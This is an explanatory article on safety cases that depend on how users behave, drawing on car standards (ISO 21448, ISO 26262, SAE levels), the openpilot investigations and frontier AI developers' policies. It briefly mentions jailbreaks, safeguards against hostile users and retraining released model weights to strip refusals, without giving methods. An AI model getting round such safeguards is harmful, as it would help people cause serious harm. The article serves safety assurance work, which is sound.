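# Can AI safety cases rest on assumptions about how users will behave?

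## Safety cases and the claims in them that depend on users

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Developers usually write one before a major decision, such as whether to open a chemical plant, sell a car or release an AI model. A reviewer looks for weaknesses in it, and a regulator or the company's board makes the decision. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) stress in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that a safety case has to show that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, not just that the developer followed a checklist of good practice. The developer bears the burden of proof, so reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

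Many of these arguments hold only if people behave in a certain way. A car that steers itself may be safe as long as the driver watches the road, and an AI agent that writes and runs code may be safe as long as a programmer reads each command before approving it. A premise about what users will or won't do is a user-conduct assumption. Car makers have worked with such assumptions for decades, while AI developers have only recently begun to write them down.

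### The parts of a safety case

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram. One notation, Goal Structuring Notation, was developed at the University of York in the early 1990s and is now maintained by a British engineering group, the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). In SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a top claim is supported by sub-claims which, if all true, are enough to establish it. A strategy explains why the sub-claims support the claim above them. Each branch ends in evidence, such as a test report or a fault analysis. Context defines the terms and the setting. An assumption is an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement" for which the author offers no evidence. The claim it is attached to holds only if the assumption is true, and the assumption applies to the whole argument under that claim.

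Writers on AI divide safety cases into slightly different parts. Buhl and colleagues list objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and they include assumptions about how people will use the system in the scope. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use claims, arguments and evidence, where the argument is the rule for inferring the claim from the evidence.

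Suppose, for example, that a car maker sells a lane-keeping system that steers the car along a motorway while cruise control holds the speed.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The lane-keeping system is acceptably safe |
| Context | Motorways with clear lane markings; ordinary licensed drivers |
| Strategy | Cover the times when the system steers correctly, then the times when it does not |
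| Sub-claim 1 | The system holds the lane almost all the time |
| Evidence for 1 | Track tests and logged road miles |
| Sub-claim 2 | When the system loses the lane, the car drifts slowly enough for the driver to steer back |
| Evidence for 2 | Trials in which alert drivers corrected a staged drift |
| **User-conduct assumption** | **The driver is watching the road and is ready to steer** |

The evidence for sub-claim 2 comes from alert drivers, so it doesn't apply to a driver who is reading a phone. Without the assumption that drivers stay alert, the argument covers only times when the system steers correctly and the driver therefore doesn't need to intervene.

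The author of this case could instead have put the assumption in the context or made it a sub-claim. Adding "for use by attentive drivers" to the context makes the top claim easier to defend but limits it to those drivers. If "drivers watch the road while the system is on" is a sub-claim, the author has to provide evidence for it. Adelard, a safety consultancy, says the assumption box can also mark a point that another party will settle. In the lane-keeping case, that party is the driver, who has never seen the safety case.

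MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), a white paper from a consortium of car makers, suppliers and engineering firms, treats the driver's conduct as a separate claim. It splits its top claim, about the safety of personal road transport, into one claim about the vehicle, one about the roads and supporting services, and one about the people in the car. The claim about people is that all appropriate measures are in place to prevent them from acting, or failing to act, in ways that let the vehicle cause harm. MISRA adds that developing this claim may still require assumptions about how drivers and passengers behave. It also warns that the top claim can fail even when the other three hold, for instance because one organisation made an invalid assumption about another's work, and that no single organisation is responsible for checking.

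A weak assumption lowers confidence in every claim that rests on it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through a fragment of an AI safety case with seven parts, all of which must hold. For 95% confidence in the overall claim, each part needs 99.3% confidence, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. If one of the seven is an assumption about users, such as that drivers will watch the road, and it deserves only 90% confidence, overall confidence drops to about 86%. More testing of the other six parts cannot raise it above 90%. This calculation treats the parts as independent and assumes the argument has no second line of support. Evidence that the car stays safe when the driver looks away would provide one, and would raise overall confidence.

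The 90% in that calculation is confidence that the assumption is true, not the share of drivers who pay attention. Trial data might support the assumption that "at least nineteen drivers in twenty will correct a drift in time", but the assumption that "the driver is always watching" is almost certainly false.

### Who watches the road

How much a car's safety case relies on the driver depends on how much of the driving the car does. SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels. The distinctions that matter most for assumptions about users are who must watch the road and who must take over.

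| Level | Who watches the road | Who must take over |
|---|---|---|
| 0: warnings or momentary help at most | Driver | Nobody; the driver is already driving |
| 1: the car steers or controls its speed | Driver | Driver, at any moment |
| 2: the car steers and controls its speed | Driver | Driver, at any moment, with or without a warning |
| 3: the car drives itself in set conditions | Car | Driver, when the car asks |
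| 4: the car drives itself in set conditions and can stop safely unaided | Car | Nobody, within those conditions |
| 5: the car drives itself everywhere | Car | Nobody |

The lane-keeping example, with cruise control running, is at Level 2, or partial automation. Its safety case depends on the driver watching continuously while having little to do. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must be awake and able to respond to a request. Levels 4 and 5 remove the human fallback, but some assumptions about people remain. MISRA points out that occupants can still cause harm through the destination they choose or how they operate the doors.

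AI assistants and agents have no widely used equivalent scale, but the same question sorts them fairly well. A coding agent that waits for approval of every command resembles Level 2, while one that works alone and stops to ask when it is unsure looks more like Level 3. The safety case for the second agent needs to show that it asks at the right moments.

### From nuclear power to frontier AI

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the first formal use of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, companies had traditionally assured safety by following set rules for product design. According to Buhl and colleagues, accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, because a company could follow the rules without examining its system as a whole. Safety cases made the company responsible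 for that examination. In the nuclear, petrochemical and rail industries, a regulator must approve the case before it grants a licence to build or operate. The method later spread to defence, aerospace, health care and automated vehicles. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider it effective, but concede that there is little empirical evidence that it works and that critics think it can give false assurance.

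Interest in safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) dates from 2024. That year the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda, and its researchers have since published templates and sketches for particular risks. The *International AI Safety Report* and the *Singapore Consensus*, two international reviews of AI safety research, also adopted the idea. Feakins and colleagues trace this spread and criticize how AI researchers have adapted the method.

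Google has gone further than other developers in using the term "safety case". Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires one before the general external release of a model that reaches a "critical capability level", at which the model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls instead for a "strong argument" that risks are contained, and mentions safety cases only in its changelog, as an inspiration for the October 2024 version. Anthropic (2026) described the policy in force in early February 2026 as requiring an "affirmative case" about misaligned models once they could automate enough AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars deployment of a model with "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", a judgment that takes the company's safeguards into account. OpenAI (2026)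 confirmed in May that this framework remains the basis of its approach. Despite the different terms, all three companies have to argue from evidence that a particular release is safe enough.

The earliest AI safety cases needed few assumptions about users because they were inability arguments, arguments that a model is too weak to cause serious harm whatever anyone asks of it. The cyber-risk case that Barrett and colleagues analysed is typical. One of its two main sub-claims is that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. If that is true, users' intentions hardly matter. Buhl and colleagues expected inability arguments to become harder to make as models improved. Google requires a safety case only for a model that has already reached the critical capability level, so its developers can no longer argue that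 it lacks the capability. They have to argue instead about safeguards and what users will attempt.

The older method is also harder to apply to AI. Lee and colleagues observe that classical safety cases depend on a fixed specification and predictable behaviour, whereas developers discover what an AI model can do after training it, and its behaviour varies with the prompt. The model a product uses may also change without the product's owner having any say. A trial showing that staff catch one version's errors is weaker evidence once the next version makes different errors. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that frontier developers do not currently give customers a safety case for the model itself. A hospital that builds a tool on someone else's model may therefore have to guess what the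 developer assumed about the model's users.

### Three assumptions about users

The most familiar assumption about user conduct is that people will check the system. The standard example is the driver of a partially automated (Level 2) car, and the closest AI equivalent is the programmer who reviews an agent's commands. The developer knows the system will make mistakes, so the safety case treats the user as a safety component and relies on them to notice those mistakes in time. These users usually mean well, but they miss mistakes because they are bored, rushed or too trusting of the system.

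A safety case may also depend on ordinary users keeping to the intended use. The maker of a motorway steering system, for example, assumes that drivers will not switch it on in a city. Buhl and colleagues give medical diagnosis as an example of a use that an AI developer might exclude from a safety case. Some users will ask for diagnoses anyway, so they note that the case may need to explain how the developer will prevent out-of-scope use. A steering system does one job, and its maker can list the roads where it should not be used, but a general-purpose assistant will attempt almost anything a user types. The car standard ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but not deliberate abuse.

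For frontier AI, much of the argument concerns that excluded area. Developers must assume that safeguards will deter or stop hostile users, who want the harmful result and will work to get it. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, its developer should make a strong argument that using it will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophe. Such an argument would probably have to show that jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, do not work reliably for long. Anthropic recommends this standard to the whole industry and expects to meet it, but does not guarantee that it will. Google's assessment likewise takes into account how likely misuse is, how likely attackers are to get past the safeguards, and how often people have tried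 before.

The lane-keeping case has no counterpart to this. Car makers do defend against thieves and hackers, under a separate cybersecurity standard, but nobody expects the safety case for a steering system to show that its owner will not drive into a crowd. The difference also affects what counts as evidence. A maker can observe a sample of drivers and estimate how often other drivers will look away, because inattentive drivers are not trying to defeat the estimate. Hostile users look for whatever the tests missed and share what they find, so attacks that rarely worked in testing may work more often later.

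Every safety case makes some assumptions about people. Even a fully self-driving (Level 5) car needs someone to maintain it. An author or reviewer therefore has to decide which assumptions about user conduct the top claim may depend on, and what evidence each one needs before the claim can depend on it.

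## Stating the assumption: intended use, foreseeable misuse and abuse

The lane-keeping case assumed that "the driver is watching the road and is ready to steer". Nobody could test that assumption, because it doesn't specify which drivers, how soon they have to steer or how often they may fail. A testable version might read: "When the car starts to drift out of its lane on a marked motorway, at least nineteen in twenty licensed drivers who have used the system for a month or more steer back within two seconds." The figures are illustrative. The example specifies a month of use because drivers who have rarely seen the system fail may watch less closely than first-time users. The car also has to drift slowly enough to give drivers the two seconds. One driver in twenty may still fail, so the author has to explain elsewhere in the safety case what happens then.

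A warning in the owner's manual shows only what the maker told drivers to do, so it is not evidence for such an assumption. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, an online essay about driver supervision, argues that exhorting drivers to pay attention "will not be enough" and that it is unreasonable to ask people to monitor highly capable automation without "a solid basis" for thinking they will notice problems and react quickly enough.

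The author also has to work out how people might break the assumption, and which of those ways the safety case must cover. For cars, the main guide is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448. It deals with systems that have no fault but are not good enough for the situation, such as a working camera that misreads a road sign. "Safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, is the absence of unreasonable risk from such shortcomings.

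### Direct and indirect misuse

ISO defines misuse as "usage in a way not intended by the manufacturer or the service provider", which does not require bad intent. A note to the definition lists overconfidence in the system as one cause. Another part of the standard acknowledges that a system's intended behaviour may not match what the driver expects.

ISO then divides misuse by its role in causing harm. Direct misuse can trigger the system's dangerous behaviour. In ISO's example, a driver switches on a motorway function in a city, and the car fails to react to a stop sign. The misuse may be only part of the cause, since the failure also depends on the car reaching a stop sign.

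Indirect misuse makes dangerous behaviour harder to control, or the resulting accident worse, without causing the behaviour itself. One of ISO's examples is a driver who falls asleep while supervising a hands-free Level 2 system and so can't steer the car back if it leaves its lane. The other is a passenger who unbuckles a seat belt while the car is driving itself.

In the lane-keeping case, the two kinds of misuse weaken different parts of the argument. Using the system in a city undermines the claim that it holds the lane almost all the time, because the evidence for that claim comes from motorways. Falling asleep undermines the claim that drivers can correct a drift.

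ISO classifies a driver's conduct the same way whether or not a safety feature counters it. Falling asleep is indirect misuse even if a camera detects it, and switching on the system in the wrong place is direct misuse even if the car can tell where it is and refuses. An author who follows this rule lists the misuse first and the countermeasure second, so a reviewer can see how much depends on the countermeasure.

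### How misuse leads to harm

ISO's cause-and-effect model starts with a "functional insufficiency", which is either a gap in the system's specification or a limit on its performance. The insufficiency has no effect until it is activated by a "triggering condition", which is a specific circumstance of the drive. For example, an emergency braking system might mistake a road sign for a vehicle and brake unnecessarily. The poor recognition is the insufficiency, and whatever makes this particular sign look like a vehicle is the triggering condition.

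The standard applies the model to a Level 2 motorway assistant with a camera that watches the driver. The assistant's sensing has one insufficiency and the driver camera has another. For harm to occur, three things have to coincide:

1. A triggering condition activates the sensing insufficiency, and the car follows the wrong trajectory.
2. The driver is inattentive and doesn't notice in time to correct it.
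3. Another triggering condition activates the camera's insufficiency, so the system doesn't detect the inattention and act on it in time.

Suppose the car follows a wrong trajectory once in 1,000 hours, drivers are inattentive 10% of the time, and the camera misses 5% of inattentive drivers. If these events are independent, all three coincide once in 200,000 hours. In practice they may share a cause. Low sun could disrupt the road-facing sensors and also stop the cabin camera from detecting the driver's eyes. If the wrong trajectories all happen in low sun, when the camera misses half of inattentive drivers, the three coincide once in 20,000 hours. The author therefore has to look for conditions that defeat both safeguards at once.

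Only one item on ISO's list is about the driver. The camera's failure counts as a shortcoming of the system, because ISO's definition of a functional insufficiency includes anything that leaves the system unable to "prevent or detect and mitigate" reasonably foreseeable misuse. The maker couldn't avoid this by leaving the camera out of the design, since an incomplete specification can also be an insufficiency. A safety case therefore needs more than the claim that the driver should have been watching. If inattention was foreseeable, the author has to explain what the car does about it. The car doesn't have to detect every sleeping driver, because SOTIF requires only the absence of unreasonable risk.

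Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, show how much this can change an assessment. They analysed a hands-free Level 2 function that switches on where it shouldn't because the car's perception software has misjudged the road. Under ISO 26262, the companion standard on faults, they assigned the hazard no special safety requirements because the driver remains responsible for the car. Under ISO 21448, they found that the same hazard could cause severe injuries, although drivers could normally control it, and that the remaining risk needed assessment. The driver in this example hasn't misused the function, because the car made it available on that road.

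### What ISO 21448 leaves out

ISO 21448 excludes deliberate alterations to the system and use intended to cause harm from its definition of misuse. Its scope also excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers, and feature abuse, meaning "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use". ISO 21448 therefore does not cover a driver who tapes over the cabin camera or steers at a pedestrian.

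A driver who reads messages on the motorway is harder to classify. Reading is deliberate and the manual forbids it, but knowingly breaking the manual's rules isn't always feature abuse. ISO treats switching a system on outside the conditions in the manual as misuse, not abuse. It also gives lack of attention at Level 2 as an example of why users need to understand a system's limits, so it can't have meant for makers to exclude the most ordinary kind of inattention as abuse. That exclusion would also leave the driver camera in ISO's example with little purpose.

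Abuse could be distinguished from foreseeable misuse by whether the driver defeats a safety measure, which would include taping over a camera but not reading a phone. It would also include hanging a weight on the steering wheel to fool a sensor that checks for hands, even though a maker could easily predict that some drivers will try it. ISO's categories don't settle such cases. An author who excludes them should name the conduct in the context of the safety case and estimate how common it is. If one driver in fifty hangs a weight on the wheel, a safety case that leaves those drivers out understates the risk on the road.

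### Deciding what is reasonably foreseeable

ISO 21448 does not itself define "reasonably foreseeable", but it adopts the vocabulary of ISO 26262, which defines the term as technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. A safety case author can look for that rate in past incidents, hazard analysis and user studies.

Past incidents are the most direct evidence of foreseeable misuse. In June 2022, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, expanded an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot to examine how the system might undermine drivers' supervision. It used crash data, vehicle tests, comparisons with other makers' cars and advice from human-factors specialists. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* describes fatal crashes involving BlueCruise. After that investigation and those crashes, the maker of a similar system could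 hardly call driver inattention unforeseeable. But a new kind of product has no incident records, and people rarely report misuse that doesn't end in a crash.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, can reveal misuse before it causes a crash, even if nobody has reported it. The analyst treats the driver as one of several controllers of the car and asks how each action a controller can take could become unsafe. The controller might fail to act, act when it is harmful to do so, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late. In the lane-keeping case, a sleeping driver doesn't steer back at all, a startled one swerves into the next lane, one who has to look up from a phone steers too late, and one who thinks the system has taken over again lets go too soon. The analyst then looks for causes, such as a display that doesn't make clear whether the system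 is on. STPA doesn't estimate how often people will misuse the system.

User studies can measure how often people misuse a system, at least for the people and conditions tested. In *Modeling and Validating Foreseeable Misuse in Safety of the Intended Functionality*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) combined such a study with hazard analysis because they found that ISO 21448 lacks concrete guidance on validating misuse scenarios. They examined drivers' overreliance on automatic emergency braking at high speed. The system is designed to suppress its intervention at such speeds, so a driver who counts on it may get no help.

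Kang and colleagues used STPA to model how the driver's overreliance could lead to a hazard, then estimated the risk with a numerical simulation. Next, they checked the scenario in a more realistic simulation, and finally they ran experiments with people in a driving simulator. The initial numerical analysis suggested that the scenario narrowly met the acceptance criteria, but the full process showed that significant risks could remain even when the braking system worked as designed.

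A developer who had stopped at the initial calculation would have accepted the scenario. A small error in the assumed behaviour of drivers can reverse a result that passes by a narrow margin, so trials with real drivers are most worthwhile in these cases. The study covers only one function and one kind of misuse, and it doesn't show how often such calculations are misleading. In ISO's terms, the overreliance is probably indirect misuse, since the driver's trust doesn't cause the system to suppress braking. The decision to suppress braking at high speed may itself be an insufficiency of specification.

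### A boundary case: openpilot

The US company comma.ai sells a device that owners install in their cars. The device runs openpilot, open-source software that can steer and control speed in more than 300 car models. ISO 21448 covers systems in series-production vehicles, so it applies to an add-on device only by analogy, but openpilot is still a good test of the standard's categories.

Comma.ai states its assumption about how users will behave more openly than most companies. Its blog post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* sets out three principles: the driver must always pay attention, the driver must always be able to take back control immediately, and the car must not change course too quickly for the driver to react safely. The company concedes that the first "obviously depends on the driver", and describes a driver camera and a hands-on-wheel detector to help. For the third,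 it calculates that the car, at its steering limits, needs 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways. In a typical motorway lane, that distance is about enough to reach the lane marking, so a driver who looks away for two seconds could miss the whole drift.

In September 2026 NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation of openpilot and about 30,000 of the devices that run it. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in all five crashes the car hit a stopped or slow-moving vehicle in its own lane. Three people died and eleven were injured. NHTSA's early review suggested that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" those vehicles. Comma.ai had already disclosed a related weakness. Its documentation page *Limitations* warns that the lane-centring function may not steer to avoid stopped or slow-moving vehicles.

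The crashes may follow the pattern of ISO's worked example, in which the system has a known weakness, the driver is inattentive and monitoring doesn't catch the inattention. Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* (2026) quotes NHTSA's plan to evaluate the system's performance and the "safeguards that are intended to ensure safe operation". The agency opened the investigation without having established that the drivers were inattentive. It also described the devices as "powered on or engaged", so openpilot may not have been driving in every crash.

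It is less clear what would count as misuse of openpilot. The Chinese technology news site 快科技 reports in *999美元自己装一套智驾出事了* (2026) that drivers may use the system on any road and set it to speeds of up to 90 mph, although it can't recognise traffic lights or stop signs. In ISO's example, using a motorway function in a city, where it misses a stop sign, is direct misuse. If comma.ai allows its system on city streets, missing a stop sign there happens during intended use. A maker that sets few limits has less misuse to analyse, but it has to show that the system is safe in many more places.

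Comma.ai's advertising also makes it harder for the company to claim that it could not foresee inattentive drivers. Lambert notes that NHTSA quoted the company's promises of "hands free driving for the car you already have" and of software that can drive "for hours without intervention", while the fine print requires an alert driver. Such promises encourage the overconfidence that ISO names as a cause of misuse.

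The most difficult question concerns modified software. In February 2026 a Toyota RAV4 in Louisiana hit an empty police car stopped on a highway with its warning lights on, killing two passengers in the Toyota's back seat. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by outside developers. When the crash investigation opened, nobody had established whether FrogPilot's changes had contributed. 快科技 reports that modified versions bypass some of the official software's safety limits, but they differ in this. Another version is sunnypilot, whose *Prohibited Safety Modifications* forbids any weakening of driver monitoring and threatens to ban devices that break the rule.

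ISO 21448 excludes deliberate alterations, but what counts as an alteration depends on whose safety case it is. Toyota would treat fitting a comma.ai device to the car as an alteration. Comma.ai would treat that as the intended use and installing FrogPilot as the alteration, while FrogPilot's developers would treat installing FrogPilot as the intended use. Toyota and comma.ai could therefore each leave the Louisiana crash out of a safety case, and FrogPilot's outside developers may never have written one. Comma.ai also publishes its code for others to change and tells them which changes are compatible with its safety model. Because it invited modification, it could foresee it, and so has good reason to analyse modified versions even though the standard wouldn't require it.

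### Misuse and abuse of AI systems

The same categories work for AI assistants and agents, as the examples below illustrate.

| Conduct | Car | AI assistant or agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct misuse | Switching on a motorway function in a city | Asking a general-purpose assistant to set a drug dose |
| Indirect misuse | Falling asleep while supervising | Approving an agent's commands without reading them |
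| Deliberate alteration | Taping over the driver camera | Retraining an openly released model to remove its refusals |
| Intent to harm | Steering at a pedestrian | Asking for help with making a weapon |

Article 3(13) of the EU's 2024 AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that doesn't accord with the system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The inclusion of interaction with other systems goes beyond ISO's definition. For example, if a company buys a tool that scores job applicants for a recruiter to review, then connects it to an agent that rejects everyone with a low score, the tool's maker may have to consider that arrangement, even though no recruiter has misread a score. The Act's definition also doesn't expressly exclude deliberate alteration or intent to harm.

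The Act also limits how far a provider can narrow the intended purpose. Article 3(12) bases that purpose on the provider's promotional materials and statements as well as its instructions and technical documentation. Under such a rule, comma.ai's advertising and warnings would both have helped define the intended use of openpilot.

Article 9 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, to estimate and evaluate the risks that may arise in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. On a literal reading, it is less clear that they must also reduce the risks from misuse. The duty to adopt risk-management measures refers back to risks identified in intended use, and a recital explains that providers don't have to give a system additional training to address foreseeable misuse, though it encourages them to consider it.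 Article 14, on human oversight, also mentions foreseeable misuse. ISO 21448 is stricter, since it treats an inability to deal with foreseeable misuse as a shortcoming of the system. The duties in Article 9 don't apply yet, so regulators have not had to settle whether providers must reduce these risks.

Developers of general-purpose assistants mostly publish lists of what users may not do. The lists differ in how they treat risky but legitimate uses. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 barred tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 allowed businesses to build consumer products that give such advice if a qualified professional reviewed the output and the business disclosed that it was using AI. Google's policy of December 2024 focused on automated decisions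 and prohibited those that materially harm people's rights without human supervision, in areas such as employment and health care.

All three companies relied on a person in these cases, so their policies created new assumptions about how users will behave. A safety case that relies on the professional's review needs evidence that the review takes place and catches errors. The policies also apply the same rules to careless and hostile uses. A clinic that skips the professional review and a person who wants to make nerve gas both break those rules, but the safety case needs a different argument for each, because an on-screen reminder might be enough for the clinic but won't stop someone who intends harm.

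ISO can leave out hostile drivers because lane-keeping adds almost nothing to the harm they could do with an ordinary car. But an AI model may give attackers a new ability. The danger then comes from the function the developer meant to provide, such as expert help with chemistry or programming. The cyber-risk case that Barrett and colleagues analysed could not have excluded people who intend harm, because it makes a claim about helping attackers.

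Frontier AI also has no settled standard, like the one for vehicle cybersecurity, to cover what a safety case leaves out, and Barrett and colleagues note that there is no standard for how much assurance is enough. Developers also can't easily tell hostile users from the rest, because a chemistry student and a poisoner may ask the same question. AI safety cases therefore have to cover users who intend harm and argue that safeguards, such as refusals and account bans, keep the risk acceptable. If a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, its safety case also has to cover deliberate alteration of the model, for the same reason that comma.ai should consider FrogPilot.

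### Looking for defeaters

Assumptions about users are easy to overlook because they often seem too obvious to write down. One way to find them is to search for "defeaters", reasons why a claim in the safety case might be false. Barrett and colleagues drew up a checklist of defeaters for AI cyber-risk cases. They recommend assigning the search to challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws, including some from outside the company, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

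Suppose the safety case for a coding agent assumes that "the programmer reads each command before approving it". A challenger might raise the following defeaters.

| Possible defeater | Unstated assumption |
|---|---|
| The user doesn't understand the commands | The user has a programmer's training |
| The command runs a script that the approval window doesn't show | Users can see everything they approve |
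| Requests arrive faster than anyone can read them | Users have enough time |
| After weeks without an error, the user approves out of habit | Users stay attentive as their trust grows |
| The user has switched on automatic approval | The approval step stays on |
| Another AI agent gives the approvals | The approver is a person |
| The user wants the harmful command to run | The user is trying to prevent harm |

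Several of these are not misuse. A user who approves a command without seeing the script inside it has done what the developer asked, and the developer needs to fix the approval window. If automatic approval is a setting the developer provides, switching it on is intended use, and the assumption is false for everyone who does so. The developer can't call something misuse after offering it as a feature, which is the same problem comma.ai faces with city streets.

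The developer can resolve a defeater by changing either the system or the safety case. For example, it could display the full script or limit the top claim to users who leave the approval step on. Barrett and colleagues suggest prioritising defeaters by how much each would reduce confidence in the top claim, whether it would break the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be true and how much work it would take to resolve. Automatic approval should rank near the top by those measures. If many users have switched it on, the argument fails, and a developer that keeps usage logs can count those users in an afternoon. Finding out whether people who still approve commands by hand have stopped reading them would take a much longer study.

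## How much credit the standards give the driver

A car maker can use an assumption about drivers to justify less demanding engineering. If nearly all drivers could steer back after a fault in the lane-keeping system, the fault would cause fewer crashes, so the maker wouldn't have to make it as rare. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), sets out how much credit the maker can claim for drivers' reactions. Unlike ISO 21448, it covers malfunctions, such as a steering controller that sends the wrong command.

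This credit matters most for driver assistance. According to *ADAS Code of Practice* (2018), a blog post on vehicle automation, the safety argument for such systems typically makes the driver ultimately responsible for safety. That argument works only if the driver can take control of a car that may be malfunctioning.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

The maker first lists the ways a system could malfunction and the driving situations in which each malfunction would be dangerous. It then rates each combination on three scales. Severity runs from S0, for no injuries, to S3, for life-threatening or fatal ones. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how common the driving situation is, regardless of how often the system malfunctions. Motorway driving is usually E4, which covers situations that take up more than a tenth of driving time.

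Controllability, rated from C0 to C3, is an estimate of how likely it is that the driver or someone else at risk, such as a pedestrian, will react in time to avoid the harm.

The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. ISO 26262 gives the levels in a table, but adding the three numbers produces the same result. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes that the highest possible sum, 10, gives ASIL D. A sum of 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, the maker needs only its ordinary quality management (QM). A hazard in class C0 needs no ASIL, however severe the injuries could be.

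| Class | Description | Share of people who can usually avoid the harm | ASIL at S3 and E4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically everyone | None |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more | B |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% | C |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | D |

The percentages come from an annex that ISO labels "informative", so they are guidance and not requirements.

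Two rules limit how much credit a maker can claim. The first, quoted in *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020), is that the maker must choose the higher class where there is reasonable doubt. The second is that the maker rates the system without its internal safety mechanisms, so if the lane-keeping system includes a driver camera to protect against inattention, that camera can't justify a better controllability rating.

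### One hazard, two ratings

Suppose a fault in the lane-keeping system steers the car out of its lane at motorway speed. A crash could kill someone, so the severity is S3, and motorway driving is common, so the exposure is E4. If the maker rates the fault C3, the sum is 10 and the system has to meet ASIL D. If the maker rates it C1, the sum is 8 and ASIL B is enough. The fault and the road are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the estimate of what drivers will do.

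The maker attaches the level to a safety goal, such as "the system must not steer the car out of its lane". A higher level requires more rigorous design, review and testing. It also sets a stricter target for random hardware failures that would violate the goal. The target is fewer than one such failure per 100 million hours of operation at ASIL D and fewer than one per 10 million at ASIL B, where it is only a recommendation.

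If the rating overestimates how many drivers can recover, uncontrolled failures will be more common than expected even when the hardware is as reliable as the maker promised. For a rough calculation, suppose the hardware fails once per 10 million hours, the limit for ASIL B. If 1% of drivers can't recover, as a C1 rating allows, there is one uncontrolled failure per billion hours. If 20% can't recover, there is one per 50 million hours, which is 20 times as many.

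Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) carried out a full analysis of this kind for NHTSA in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*. They derived five safety goals and 47 functional safety requirements for a generic lane-centring system, including some for the sensors that monitor the driver's awareness. A safety case author can use their work to see how much of a design one rating affects.

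In some cases, credit for the driver helps to remove the special requirements. Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, gives the example of a car that leaves a motorway on a tight curve with adaptive cruise control switched on. The radar may not detect the car ahead, so the system may not slow down enough to avoid hitting it. The severity is S3 and the exposure is E2. ISO 26262's example tables suggest a controllability rating of C0 or C1 for the loss of a driver assistance system, which makes the hazard QM. A rating of C3 would make it ASIL B. Van Eikema Hommes found it unclear what evidence supported the lower rating. The final level could still be higher, because the maker has to use the worst result from all the driving situations it analyses.

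When there is no valid data, she proposes rating severity alone instead, as the aviation software standard DO-178C does. This is the most cautious approach because it assumes that every dangerous situation will arise and that no driver can prevent harm. Some in the car industry object to the cost. A maker would also get no credit for making a car safer by weakening the steering motor so that a fault produces a gentle pull instead of a violent one.

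### What a test of 20 drivers shows

The usual guide to evidence for controllability is the *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009), where ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems. It came from RESPONSE 3, a European car industry project with funding from the European Commission. The *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2021) still refers makers to it for systems up to Level 2.

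The code allows a final proof of controllability by a panel of experts from several disciplines, a test with "naive" subjects (ordinary drivers with no inside knowledge of the system), or a direct recommendation from the team that developed the system. If 20 naive subjects face the fault and all avoid the crash, the test is sufficient for C2 under the code.

Suppose that the 20 drivers are a random sample of all drivers, and that a share *p* of all drivers would avoid the crash. The chance that all 20 succeed is *p*²⁰, which is 5% when *p* is 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.86. If the true share were lower, a perfect result would occur less than one time in twenty. The test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that at least 86% of drivers can avoid the crash, which falls short of the 90% threshold for C2.

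By the same reasoning, to show with 95% confidence that at least a share *p* of drivers would pass, the maker must test ln(0.05)/ln(*p*) drivers, rounded up, with no failures.

| Drivers tested, all successful | Share of all drivers this shows can cope | Chance of passing if the true share is 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86% | 82% |
| 29 | 90% | 75% |
| 299 | 99% | 5% |

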